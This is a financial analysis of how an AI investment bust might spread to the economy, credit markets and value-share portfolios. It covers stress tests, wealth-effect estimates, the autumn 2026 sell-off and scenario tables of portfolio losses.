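Officials have become more concerned as the debt has grown. In November 2025, Philip Jefferson, then vice chair of the Fed, warned that leverage in the AI sector might increase, which would increase losses if investors changed their minds, according to the trade magazine Treasury Today. A year later, his colleague Michelle Bowman warned that disappointing returns could cause share prices to fall sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). She added that complex financing made it harder to judge whether the other party to a deal could pay.

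The Bank of England has published the most specific test. In July 2026 it imagined a collapse in expectations for AI that had these effects:

- the American share market falls by 45 per cent over six quarters
- credit spreads on corporate debt rise by 3.5 percentage points
- British output falls by 2.2 per cent

Higher credit spreads caused about half of the damage to British output, and lower share prices about 36 per cent. The Bank concluded that British banks could cope, since they had already passed stress tests that assumed worse economic conditions. It also judged that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

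This supports the view that an AI crash need not become a banking crisis. But a 45 per cent fall in the whole American market would probably hurt many value shares, even if every bank survived. The scenario assumed that the markets for American and British government bonds kept working, and the Bank warned that financial stability could suffer more if those markets came under pressure. The exercise did not test American banks or private-credit funds.

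Credit markets offer a separate view. A rough formula turns a credit spread into a yearly chance of default:

chance of default = credit spread / proportion of the debt lost in a default.

If lenders usually lose 60 per cent when a borrower defaults, a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the spread corresponds to a rise of about 5.8 percentage points in the yearly chance of default. This figure overstates the rise in defaults that investors expect, because part of the spread compensates them for bearing risk. The same calculation works with the price of default protection on a single company.

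In the autumn of 2026, credit spreads did not suggest that investors expected a general credit freeze. 樊 reports that the Fed found corporate bond spreads still below their long-term median at the end of October. Since the spring, they had changed little for investment-grade companies and risen slightly for high-yield ones. In late November, the Bank of England reported that spreads had widened for lower-rated AI borrowers, but that the effects on other markets remained limited. However, spreads had also been low in early 2007, a few months before the credit crisis began.

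## How an AI bust would reach the earnings of companies outside the sector

An AI bust could cut the profits of companies with no AI business even if every lender stayed healthy. Data-centre builders would order less, and shareholders who felt poorer would spend less. Some companies in value funds also depend on AI more than their owners may realise.

### How much of the growth came from AI

Estimates of AI's share of recent American growth range from about two-thirds to almost nothing, largely because some leave out imports. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, by the investment firm Apollo, found that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to output over three quarters. Montgomery Investment Management's *What could a crash look like?* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of 1 point, or 63 per cent of growth, for the first half of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for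 a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts the share at a third.

The treatment of imports matters because GDP measures only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, which leaves GDP unchanged. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. His calculation overstated how much growth depended on AI because it removed the investment but not the imports that came with it.

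US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In that quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Analysts at Euler told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off growth. Taken alone, this figure is as misleading as the high estimates, because the same equipment also adds to growth as investment.

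Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have looked without the build-out. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. In the model, the build-out raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent in total since mid-2024 and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Including the accompanying rise in share prices doubled the effect on GDP to 0.6 per cent.

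Furman puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. If a quarter of that goes to American producers, even a complete halt would directly remove only about 0.6 per cent of GDP. In his model, a milder reversal, in which the extra spending and the gains in AI shares both disappear, would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

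Other economists also expect a slowdown without a recession, including those at the University of Hawaiʻi (*U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026) and the research firm Capital Economics (as reported in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). But Capital Economics assumes that demand for AI services stays firm, and weak demand is one of the most likely causes of a bust.

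Furman warns that his result comes from a single model. The version he used assumes that people form their expectations from past patterns, so it probably leaves out much of the fear that a crash can cause. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) similarly argues that a disorderly fall in markets would make households and companies more uncertain and lead them to spend less.

### From slower growth to lower profits

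When sales fall, profits usually fall by a larger percentage, because a company must pay fixed costs such as rent and many salaries however much it sells. The table shows a hypothetical company with fixed costs of $30 million.

| $ million | Normal year | Sales fall 2% | Sales fall 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Costs that vary with sales | 60 | 58.8 | 57 |
| Fixed costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
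| Profit | 10 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Change in profit | | −8% | −20% |

Value companies had little expected growth to absorb such a loss. In November 2026 analysts expected 2027 profits to grow by 2.5 per cent at large value companies and 41 per cent at growth companies, according to *从追逐AI到拥抱防御* (赵, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. An 8 per cent loss would turn the value companies' expected gain into a fall of about 6 per cent.

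A temporary loss of this size lowers the share price only slightly. If the payments on the earlier $62.50 share drop by 8 per cent for two years and then recover, the share loses about 1 per cent of its value. If they drop by 20 per cent, it loses 3 per cent. An ordinary slowdown would cause a large fall in value shares only if investors expected much of the damage to be permanent or demanded a higher return.

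### What shareholders would stop buying

Consumer spending grew faster in 2026 than wages could explain. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) calculates that total wages, after inflation, had risen only 0.6 per cent in a year, while the first official estimate put consumption growth at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent. He thinks richer households were spending some of their gains from shares.

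Economists measure this wealth effect in cents of extra yearly spending per dollar of extra wealth. Econbrowser cites a Banque de France study by Bigot and Espic that put it at 2.7 cents for American shares. On that estimate, rising share prices produced about half of the 2 per cent growth in consumption in 2025. Spending growth could therefore slow by about a percentage point if share prices stopped rising, and by more if they fell.

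Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, uses a wealth effect of 2 cents on the dollar. He assumes that share prices fall by a quarter and households lose $10 trillion, which implies that they own about $40 trillion of shares. In *The Economist* in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-highest official, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one after 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She expected it to cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply a wealth effect of roughly 3.5 cents.

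Montgomery Investment Management, an Australian fund manager, says household spending changes by 34 cents for each dollar change in wealth, up from 9 cents before the pandemic. That may be true of some group of customers over a short period, but it can't be right for the whole country. Montgomery cites an estimate by Baker that a return to normal share valuations would cost the average household $300,000, and concludes that each household would spend over $100,000 less. Across more than 130 million American households, that would eliminate over half of all consumer spending. In 2022, when American shares lost about a fifth of their value, consumer spending still rose after inflation.

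Suppose the seven technology companies that made up 30 per cent of the American market in April 2026 lose half their value, or $11.2 trillion, and no other share price changes. If households bear two-thirds of the loss, directly or through funds and pensions, they lose about $7.5 trillion. The table compares this with Gopinath's crash, taking GDP as $33 trillion.

| Spending cut per dollar lost | The seven companies halve | A crash like the one after 2000 |
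|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $150 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $400 billion (1.2%) |
| 2.7 cents | $200 billion (0.6%) | $540 billion (1.6%) |
| 3.5 cents | $260 billion (0.8%) | $700 billion (2.1%) |

GDP would initially fall by somewhat less than these amounts, because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. It could later fall by more, as companies with fewer customers cut jobs. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), Mitra and Rapach, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, study falls of 25, 35 and 50 per cent in the S&P 500 and project "substantive declines" in consumption.

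In a bust confined to AI shares, the investment and wealth effects together might reduce GDP by about 1 per cent. An economy growing at 2 per cent or more could absorb that without shrinking. A crash on the scale of 2000 would reduce GDP by about twice as much and could cause a recession even without a credit freeze.

Falling share prices may have begun to weaken consumer spending in October 2026. Share prices peaked on 6 October, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled that month, although incomes rose by 0.7 per cent. One month of data can't show whether households were reacting to their losses.

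Among value companies, spending cuts would probably hurt restaurant chains, hotels and carmakers more than food producers or water companies. Rich households own most shares, and they can easily postpone a new car or eat out less. Baker notes that restaurant spending had been growing at a yearly rate of 8.8 per cent after inflation.

### AI shares inside value funds

Large value funds held much more technology in 2026 than a year earlier. The June revision of the Russell 1000 Value index added part of Apple and Microsoft and removed Alphabet. In one fund that tracks the index, the weight of the seven big technology companies rose from 7 to 18 per cent in a year, according to CFi.CN's *投资者逃离AI却不知 基金持仓已大幅增加* (2026). Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, the fund's three largest holdings, made up about 17 per cent.

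Under the index's rules, this could happen without the shares becoming cheap. FTSE Russell ranks companies by book value relative to price and by past and expected growth, then divides them so that the value and growth indices each contain roughly half of the market's total value. Suppose the fastest-growing companies are worth 30 per cent of the market. The growth index has room for another 20 per cent, which might include Apple and Microsoft. If the fastest growers' share rises to 50 per cent, they fill the growth index by themselves, and Apple and Microsoft move to the value index even if their own prices have not changed.

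The seven companies have much less weight in indices built on other rules. An equal-weight version of the S&P 500 holds about 0.2 per cent in each company and resets the weights every quarter, so the seven together make up about 1.4 per cent. A small-value index excludes them because they are too big.

| Index | Weight of the seven companies | Direct loss if they halve |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American market (April 2026) | 30% | 15% |
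| Russell 1000 Value (November 2026) | 18% | 9% |
| S&P 500, equal weight | about 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Small value | 0% | 0% |

These weights do not capture all AI exposure. Roughly one in seven companies in the equal-weight index is a technology company, and small-value funds can own builders or parts makers that supply data centres. In a fund weighted by company size, a supplier's weight grows as its share price rises. *Most Small-Cap Value Funds Weight by Size* (Mauck, 2026) describes a small-value fund that instead puts the most money into the cheapest shares. Such a fund would tend to reduce its stake in a supplier whose shares had become expensive.

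The table may also overstate the danger to the Russell value index. CFi.CN reports that the fund's new technology holdings were mostly Apple and Microsoft rather than chipmakers, and Apple earns most of its money from phones and related services.

**Industrial companies.** Caterpillar is best known for construction machinery, but it also sells generators to data centres. Brady (2026), in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*, writes that it now trades like an AI infrastructure share because so much of its growth comes from those sales. By 20 November its shares had fallen about 28 per cent in a month.

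A company can be this sensitive even if most of its customers have nothing to do with AI. A share that will pay $5 next year, with payments growing at 3 per cent a year and a required return of 8 per cent, is worth $100. If the end of the data-centre boom lowers the growth rate to 2 per cent, the price drops to $83, even though next year's payment is the same. To judge such a company, an investor needs to know how much of its expected growth, as well as its current sales, comes from data centres.

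Buying foreign shares can increase an investor's exposure to an AI bust. Capital Economics expects an AI pullback to hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States, because they make much of the AI equipment. CFi.CN reports that chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had grown from 16 to 27 per cent of emerging-market funds within a year.

### Which companies could gain

Some companies lost value in early 2026 because investors feared that AI would work well enough to hurt their business. At the end of January, Anthropic released a tool for legal work, such as reviewing contracts. By 5 February, software shares in one ETF had lost almost $1 trillion in seven days, according to *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026). Within four weeks, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell to prices that suggested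 a serious risk of default.

The selling then spread to industries where value investors often look for shares. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) describes how shares of insurance brokers fell after the launch of a program tied to OpenAI, and how wealth managers such as Charles Schwab fell after a small start-up released a tool. Logistics shares also dropped sharply after an announcement by a former karaoke company with quarterly sales of under $2 million.

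Investors were selling companies threatened by AI, but they were also selling Microsoft and Amazon because they doubted that AI spending would pay off. Julia Wang of Nomura said, "Those two things can't be true at the same time." If she is right, an AI bust should help the threatened companies, so a portfolio that owns them has a partial hedge.

But both fears can be justified. AI might do a broker's work well while competition keeps its price so low that the companies that built it never recover their investment. Their shares would crash, and the broker would still lose customers. The companies threatened by AI gain from a bust only if it happens because AI works less well than expected. If overbuilding causes the bust, unused data centres could make AI cheaper and increase the threat to those companies.

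The possible gain is also fairly small. If software shares regained the whole $1 trillion, that would offset less than a tenth of the $11.2 trillion lost in the example. But a value fund that owns many threatened companies and few AI shares could gain more than it loses directly.

Companies outside the sector would also get relief because AI companies would stop competing with them for workers, materials and loans. Baker reports that businesses in parts of the country could not find construction workers. Furman found that construction spending on projects other than data centres and power had fallen by 13 per cent in a year after adjusting for costs, with factories down 22 per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that price rises linked to AI, notably for memory chips and software, were large enough to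 raise overall inflation.

Tariffs, deportations and empty offices held back construction along with the AI boom, so an AI bust would bring back only some of the lost projects. Cheaper electricity would help steelmakers but hurt power companies, and value funds often own both.

Lower interest rates could help more widely. Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the roughly 1-percentage-point rise in ten-year Treasury yields over the previous year, though he has doubts. If the invented company with $10 million of profit also had $50 million of debt, a 1-point fall in its interest rate would save it $0.5 million a year, more than half of the $0.8 million it would lose if sales fell by 2 per cent. But if it renewed only a fifth of its debt each year, it would save just $0.1 million in the first year.

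Furman's estimates already allow for changes in interest rates, so subtracting the benefit of lower rates from them would count it twice. The higher estimates of lost consumer spending do not include this benefit, and lower rates would soften those losses over time. The relief depends on healthy lenders and a central bank that is free to cut rates. In the first year, lost orders and lower consumer spending would probably outweigh this relief for most companies.

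Home builders could be an exception. Baker notes that housing construction had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters as mortgage rates rose, so builders have more to gain from cheaper loans than most companies. But they would still need buyers who had not lost their house deposits in the share market.

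## Value shares and other assets in the AI sell-off of autumn 2026

American AI shares fell steeply twice in the autumn of 2026. Most other American shares rose during the first fall, in October, but almost the whole market fell during the second, in the week to 20 November. From the S&P 500's peak on 6 October to 20 November, the index lost 12 per cent and Nvidia lost 48 per cent, according to Hedgeweek.

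### Two very different falls

| | October | Week to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| S&P 500, equal weight | +4.8% | −6.6% |
| AI shares (October) or technology sector (November) | −13% | −12.2% |
| The rest of the S&P 500 | +8% | −6.6% |

The October figures come from the Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). They are consistent with each other if AI shares made up about 42 per cent of the index. That is plausible, since the technology sector alone made up 37 per cent in November and several large AI companies, such as Alphabet and Amazon, belong to other sectors. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* also puts the S&P 500's October loss at less than 1 per cent, and reports that chipmakers' shares fell 15.6 per cent.

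The November figures come from another newsletter, Der Stieg's *Beneath the Index* (2026), and news agencies confirm the main one. The S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67 on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). The weekly gain given in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) implies a close of 6,910.39 on 20 November, 8.6 per cent lower. The same two reports imply that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies with less exposure to technology, fell 8.0 per cent.

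Technology accounted for only about half of the S&P 500's fall that week. All eleven sectors lost money, but by very different amounts:

- communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta: 9.4 per cent
- basic materials: 8.0 per cent
- property: 4.3 per cent
- utilities: 3.1 per cent
- consumer staples, such as food and household goods: 1.9 per cent

The equal-weight index better reflects the typical company. If its technology companies, which are one in seven of its members, lost 12.2 per cent on average, the others lost about 5.6 per cent.

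Companies with steady sales held up best, as one would expect if investors feared a recession. Consumer staples had gained 12 per cent between 6 October and mid-November, according to CFi.CN, so they kept most of that gain through the worst week. Materials companies, whose sales depend more on the economy, lost almost as much as the whole index.

*Value vs. Growth* (Zaccardi, 2026) reports that a fund holding the growth half of the S&P 500 fell 19.9 per cent from the peak on 6 October to the low on 20 November. The whole index fell 12 per cent, so if growth shares made up half of it at the start, the value half must have lost about 4 per cent. By 30 November the matching value fund was not far from its high.

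In a more widely quoted comparison, the Russell 1000 Value index rose 25 per cent in the year to mid-November, while the Growth index fell 1.8 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence about the sell-off, because part of the gap had other causes. Energy shares had returned 41 per cent by the end of November, helped by the war with Iran. The value index's membership also changed in June, so its return for the year combines two different sets of companies. CFi.CN reports that the change helped the index.

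### Treasuries, gold and foreign shares

Government bonds gave some protection in October but little in November. Holders of ten-year Treasuries earned about 3 per cent in October, including interest, as the yield fell from 5.29 to 4.94 per cent. Investors were also buying most shares outside AI that month, so this was hardly a flight to safety.

Shares of nearly every kind fell in the week to 20 November, so a flight to safety would have been easier to recognise then. Yields eased, but Brady reports that the ten-year Treasury yield was still close to 5 per cent. She quotes Bruce Lee, who runs a wealth management firm: "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it". The yield was 4.92 per cent a week later, then rose to 5.08 per cent on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). From 30 October to 2 December, ten-year Treasuries lost a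 little over half a per cent, even after counting interest.

Yields probably stayed high because investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again to fight inflation, and because foreign demand for Treasuries had weakened. Brady reports that purchases by America's trading partners were 60 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Even so, Treasuries did far better than shares, and their yields did not jump as they had in the dash for cash of March 2020. Treasuries protected investors' money but earned too little to offset losses elsewhere.

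Investors did not rush to buy gold in October. They withdrew $1.8 billion from the largest American gold fund that month, its biggest outflow since June, according to the Kobeissi Letter. Withdrawals are only indirect evidence about the price, and one fund is a small part of the gold market.

Foreign shares gave investors little protection, especially in countries that make AI equipment. On 6 November South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell 8.8 per cent and trading stopped for a time. In the week to 20 November the Kospi lost 8 per cent and Taiwan's index lost 17.5 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. European shares also fell sharply on 20 November.

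These losses followed very large gains. Carlson (2026) points out in *A Strange Year in the Stock Market* that even before the worst week, South Korea and Taiwan were in bear markets (falls of at least 20 per cent from a peak), yet funds tracking them still had the highest returns of the year among 46 countries. An investor who had owned these funds since January was therefore much better off than one who bought them in October to avoid American technology shares.

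### What drove the November fall

Bad news for AI companies came from several directions within three weeks:

- **3 November:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher AI regulation and slower data-centre construction. Two days later, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost $2.3 trillion in value.
- **12 November:** Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.
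- **17 November:** Nvidia reported that its revenue had grown 103 per cent in a year, but its shares soon gave up their initial gains.
- **18 November:** The Fed published minutes in which officials expected further rate rises and warned about the financing of AI companies.
- **19 November:** Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its first public share sale. Its shares rose 17 per cent that day and fell about 9 per cent the next.
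- **20 November:** President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad.

NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) also points to the Fed's September rate increase, which raised borrowing costs for AI companies. With so many shocks in such a short time, nobody can measure the effect of each one.

Most of this news does not explain why value shares fell. Neither a tax on foreign data centres nor a new chief executive at Nvidia would reduce a food producer's profits. Higher interest rates can lower all share prices, but Treasury yields eased in the week when value shares fell most. Investors must therefore have become more pessimistic about profits in general, demanded a larger premium for holding shares, or sold for reasons unrelated to the companies.

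Much of the direct evidence of forced selling dates from before the worst week. Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff* reported on 6 November that wealthy investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan faced margin calls and that forced sales were making the falls worse. Aspex, a Hong Kong hedge fund, lost 16 per cent in October.

Hedge funds around the world had also been selling. In five trading days in October, they reversed all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025. In the first week of November they cut risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Among American funds that bet on both rising and falling shares, net leverage (bets on rises minus bets on falls, as a percentage of capital) dropped by five percentage points in one day, to 42 per cent.

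Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*, published on 23 November, reported the same measure at 41 per cent. These funds had therefore made most of their cuts before value shares' worst week. Morgan Stanley found that hedge funds' trading affected prices less in November than in October, and that systematic trading, in which computers buy and sell by fixed rules, had become more important.

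Hedge funds seem unlikely to have been the main cause of the fall in value shares. During the November sell-off, Goldman Sachs saw more interest from them in financial and industrial companies, and JPMorgan found that their positions in retailers of food and other staples had reached historical highs. Funds selling whatever they could to meet margin calls would probably not have behaved this way.

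Trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, are the best-documented systematic sellers. Goldman estimated that they had sold $57 billion of shares in a month and were now betting on a further fall in American shares. They often trade contracts on a whole index, so their selling puts pressure on every company in it, including those with no connection to AI.

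Sales of $57 billion were small for a market worth about $75 trillion. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that each dollar of selling lowers the market's total value by about $5. At that rate, the sales would lower prices by about 0.4 per cent. The effect could be larger over a few hours when buyers are scarce, but it would have to be many times larger to explain a weekly fall of 8.6 per cent.

Leveraged ETFs probably added some selling. The S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent on 20 November, according to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). If American leveraged ETFs had $100 billion of capital, all in funds promising twice the index's daily return, they would have had to sell about $7.4 billion of shares that day. Funds tied to chipmakers would have sold more, because some of those shares fell by 12 to 14 per cent.

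Goldman also found that institutional investors other than hedge funds still held relatively large positions in shares, so there had been no general withdrawal from the market. Forced and rule-based selling probably made the November fall worse, but the known amounts of such selling are too small to explain most of it. A sudden rise in the return investors demanded for holding any share more likely explains the fall in value shares, although no one can observe that return directly.

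### "Leaving tech, not the market"

Market commentators disagreed on 20 November about how widespread the selling was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, quotes the technology analyst Luke Lango, who wrote just before 1 p.m., "Money is leaving tech, not the market", and noted that the Dow and the equal-weight S&P 500 were up at the time. Benedicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, thought that investors were "panic selling".

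Trading that afternoon supported Lowe's view. By 1:44 p.m. the Dow was down 0.7 per cent and the S&P 500 was down 2.2 per cent, according to the Associated Press article *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026). The S&P 500 closed down 3.7 per cent, and the Dow closed more than 10 per cent below its record. The VIX, which uses S&P 500 option prices to measure how much volatility investors expect, rose to nearly 36 that week, its highest level in 19 months.

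Lango's description fits October well. Investors sold AI shares and bought other companies, and the S&P 500 without AI shares reached a record high on the last trading day of the month. The description does not fit the week to 20 November, when the average company outside technology lost more than 5 per cent. Panic does not fully describe that week either. If investors had wanted to get out of every share at any price, staples would probably have fallen by more than 2 per cent, and investors would probably not have bought more than $81 billion of new shares in one company.

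### Measured against a systemic crisis

The autumn sell-off did not meet the definition of a systemic crisis, although some weak companies found it much harder to borrow.

Strong companies could still borrow. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that corporate bond sales had passed their pandemic-era record by late October. In September, investors were cautious about highly rated AI bonds but bid strongly for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

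The average credit spread for investment-grade companies worldwide rose to 1.29 percentage points in October, the highest since May 2025, according to *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. AI borrowing, higher oil prices and political turmoil in France all contributed. The American average was 0.87 points, below its ten-year average of about 1.09. The Export-Import Bank of Korea postponed a bond sale in yen, a sign of nervous investors but not of a general freeze in the bond market.

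In November the gap in borrowing costs between strong and weak companies widened. Investment-grade spreads rose by just 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). For a sound company that borrows $1 billion, this adds $1.1 million a year in interest. The weakest companies, rated CCC, had to pay more than 12 percentage points above the government's rate. If lenders lose 60 per cent in a default, as assumed before, that spread implies a yearly default chance of at most about 20 per cent.

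Some AI companies were also under pressure. In mid-October, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that borrowing costs had surged for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. SpaceX had to offer 8.3 per cent on a $32 billion debt sale. That is expensive, but companies can rarely attempt a sale this large during a credit freeze.

**Trading and institutions.** Markets kept working. The trading halt in South Korea, during a steep fall, was temporary, and Anthropic completed the largest first share sale on record in the worst week of the American sell-off. Hedge funds lost more than 3 per cent on average that week, which is painful but far from ruinous for funds with moderate leverage. News reports from the period describe heavy losses at several funds but no failure of a bank, insurer or large fund.

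The economic figures published by early December mostly looked healthy. Employers had 7.7 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, and manufacturing expanded in November for an eleventh month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Private employers added 76,000 jobs in November. In a University of Michigan survey, however, households with the largest shareholdings reported that their finances had worsened. This fits the wealth effect, but a fall in their spending would take longer to appear in the data.

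On 2 December traders were almost certain that the Fed would raise interest rates the following week. Few investors can have expected a systemic crisis if they thought the Fed was about to raise rates, because it cut them in the crises of 2008 and 2020.

### The rebound and its limits

Shares recovered most of that week's losses by early December. The next table uses closing prices from the reports already cited, from Xinhua's *纽约股市三大股指3日涨跌不一* (2026) and from 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

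| | Week to 20 November | 20 November to 3 December | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −8.6% | +7.2% | −1.5% |
| Dow | −8.0% | +6.3% | −0.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −10.0% | +9.5% | −2% |

The rebound began on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang. By Wednesday the S&P 500 had gained 3.9 per cent and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, 4.7 per cent. It was the American market's best week in more than a year (Troise 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). Small companies have little to gain from a change of management at Nvidia, so their rise suggests that much of the earlier fall reflected fear or forced selling. The rise does not help distinguish between the two, since prices would recover after either.

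The recovery was still incomplete on 4 December, when the S&P 500 was about 7 per cent below its October peak and Nvidia was again leading technology shares down. Treasuries had lost a little value since October. Spreads on the weakest companies' bonds were still very high in late November, after shares had begun to recover.

By early December, AI shares and defensive shares were moving in opposite directions again. On 1 December technology rose 1.7 per cent, while staples fell 1.0 per cent and health care 1.5 per cent. On 4 December technology fell 3.8 per cent, while health care rose 1.6 per cent and staples 1.0 per cent. Diversification was again protecting investors from bad news about AI, as it had in October.

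This evidence is encouraging for owners of value shares, but it covers only two months. Large value shares also held up at first in the Depression, before their heaviest losses. According to a study by the broker E*Trade that Lichtenberg cites, the S&P 500 had 14 falls from 1983 to early 2025 in which it closed at least 10 per cent below a record high, and five of them became bear markets. The sell-off also does not show how value shares would fare if large lenders failed.

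Value shares had also become more expensive. Zaccardi reports that the gap in price-earnings ratios between American value and growth shares had nearly disappeared by late November. In mid-November, analysts at Barclays attributed the strong returns of staples to investors paying more for each dollar of profit rather than to higher profits. They found that the sector's price-earnings ratio, relative to the market's, had reached a level normally seen only in recessions. By December 2026, value shares largely lacked the low starting prices that had helped them after 2000.

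## What a diversified value portfolio would lose in three kinds of AI downturn

The sell-off of autumn 2026 was too short and shallow to show what an investor could lose in a full AI bust. Returns from earlier crashes give a rough idea of the losses in three kinds of downturn. In a contained bust, AI shares halve but the economy keeps growing. In a bust with a recession, customers spend less but sound companies can still borrow. In a systemic crisis, the lenders themselves are in trouble.

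The calculations compare an index fund of the whole American stock market, a fund of value shares, and a mixed portfolio of 70 per cent value shares, 20 per cent ten-year Treasuries and 10 per cent gold. The results illustrate possible losses and are not forecasts.

### Where the inputs come from

| % return | Contained bust | Bust with recession | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | −20 | −38 | −45 |
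| Value shares | −5 | −20 | −45 |
| Ten-year Treasuries | +5 | +15 | +20 |
| Gold | 0 | +10 | +5 |

In the **contained bust** scenario, share returns are close to those of 2022, when the market lost 20 per cent and large value shares lost 7.5 per cent without a recession or a financial crisis. Value shares lose slightly less than in 2022 because they gained 7 per cent in 2000, the first year of the internet bust. Treasuries earn a year's interest and gold stays flat.

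In a **bust with recession**, the market loses what it lost in 2000–2002, and value shares lose 20 per cent, as Russell's large value index did from the end of 2000 to the end of 2002. Treasuries gained 42 per cent and gold 20 per cent over the three years 2000–2002, but the table uses much lower returns for both because high inflation in 2026 could limit interest-rate cuts.

**Systemic crisis.** These figures are based on the crisis of 2007–2009. The index fund's loss of 45 per cent lies between the S&P 500's loss of 37 per cent in 2008 and its fall of about 57 per cent from its October 2007 peak to its March 2009 low. Large value shares lost 37 or 49 per cent over 2007 and 2008, depending on the index. Treasuries and gold earn roughly what they earned in 2008.

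In the contained case, an index fund with two-fifths of its value in AI shares would lose 20 per cent if those shares halved and everything else stayed flat. By the Bank of England's broader count, AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 in June 2026, which would raise the loss to 25 per cent.

The 5 per cent loss on value shares may be optimistic for a fund that tracks the Russell value index. If the share prices of the seven big technology companies halved, the fund would lose 9 per cent of its value from those holdings alone. Its other shares would then have to gain about 5 per cent to limit the total loss to 5 per cent.

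### The loss and the advantage

The mixed portfolio's return is

0.7 × value shares + 0.2 × Treasuries + 0.1 × gold.

In a systemic crisis this gives −31.5 + 4 + 0.5, or −27 per cent. The next table shows each portfolio's loss and its advantage over the index fund in percentage points.

| | Contained bust | Bust with recession | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund, loss | 20% | 38% | 45% |
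| Value shares, loss | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Value shares, advantage | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Mixed portfolio, loss | 2.5% | 10% | 27% |
| Mixed portfolio, advantage | 17.5 | 28 | 18 |

Value shares beat the index by slightly more in the recession than in the contained bust, although they lose four times as much. In the systemic crisis, they lose more than twice as much as in the recession and no longer beat the index. Performance relative to the index is a poor measure of safety on its own, because a fund can beat the index by a wide margin and still lose a fifth of its owner's money.

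The mixed portfolio keeps an 18-point advantage in the systemic crisis. Holding 30 per cent of the money outside shares accounts for 13.5 of those points, so cash that earned nothing would have provided three-quarters of the protection. Gains on Treasuries and gold account for only the other 4.5 points.

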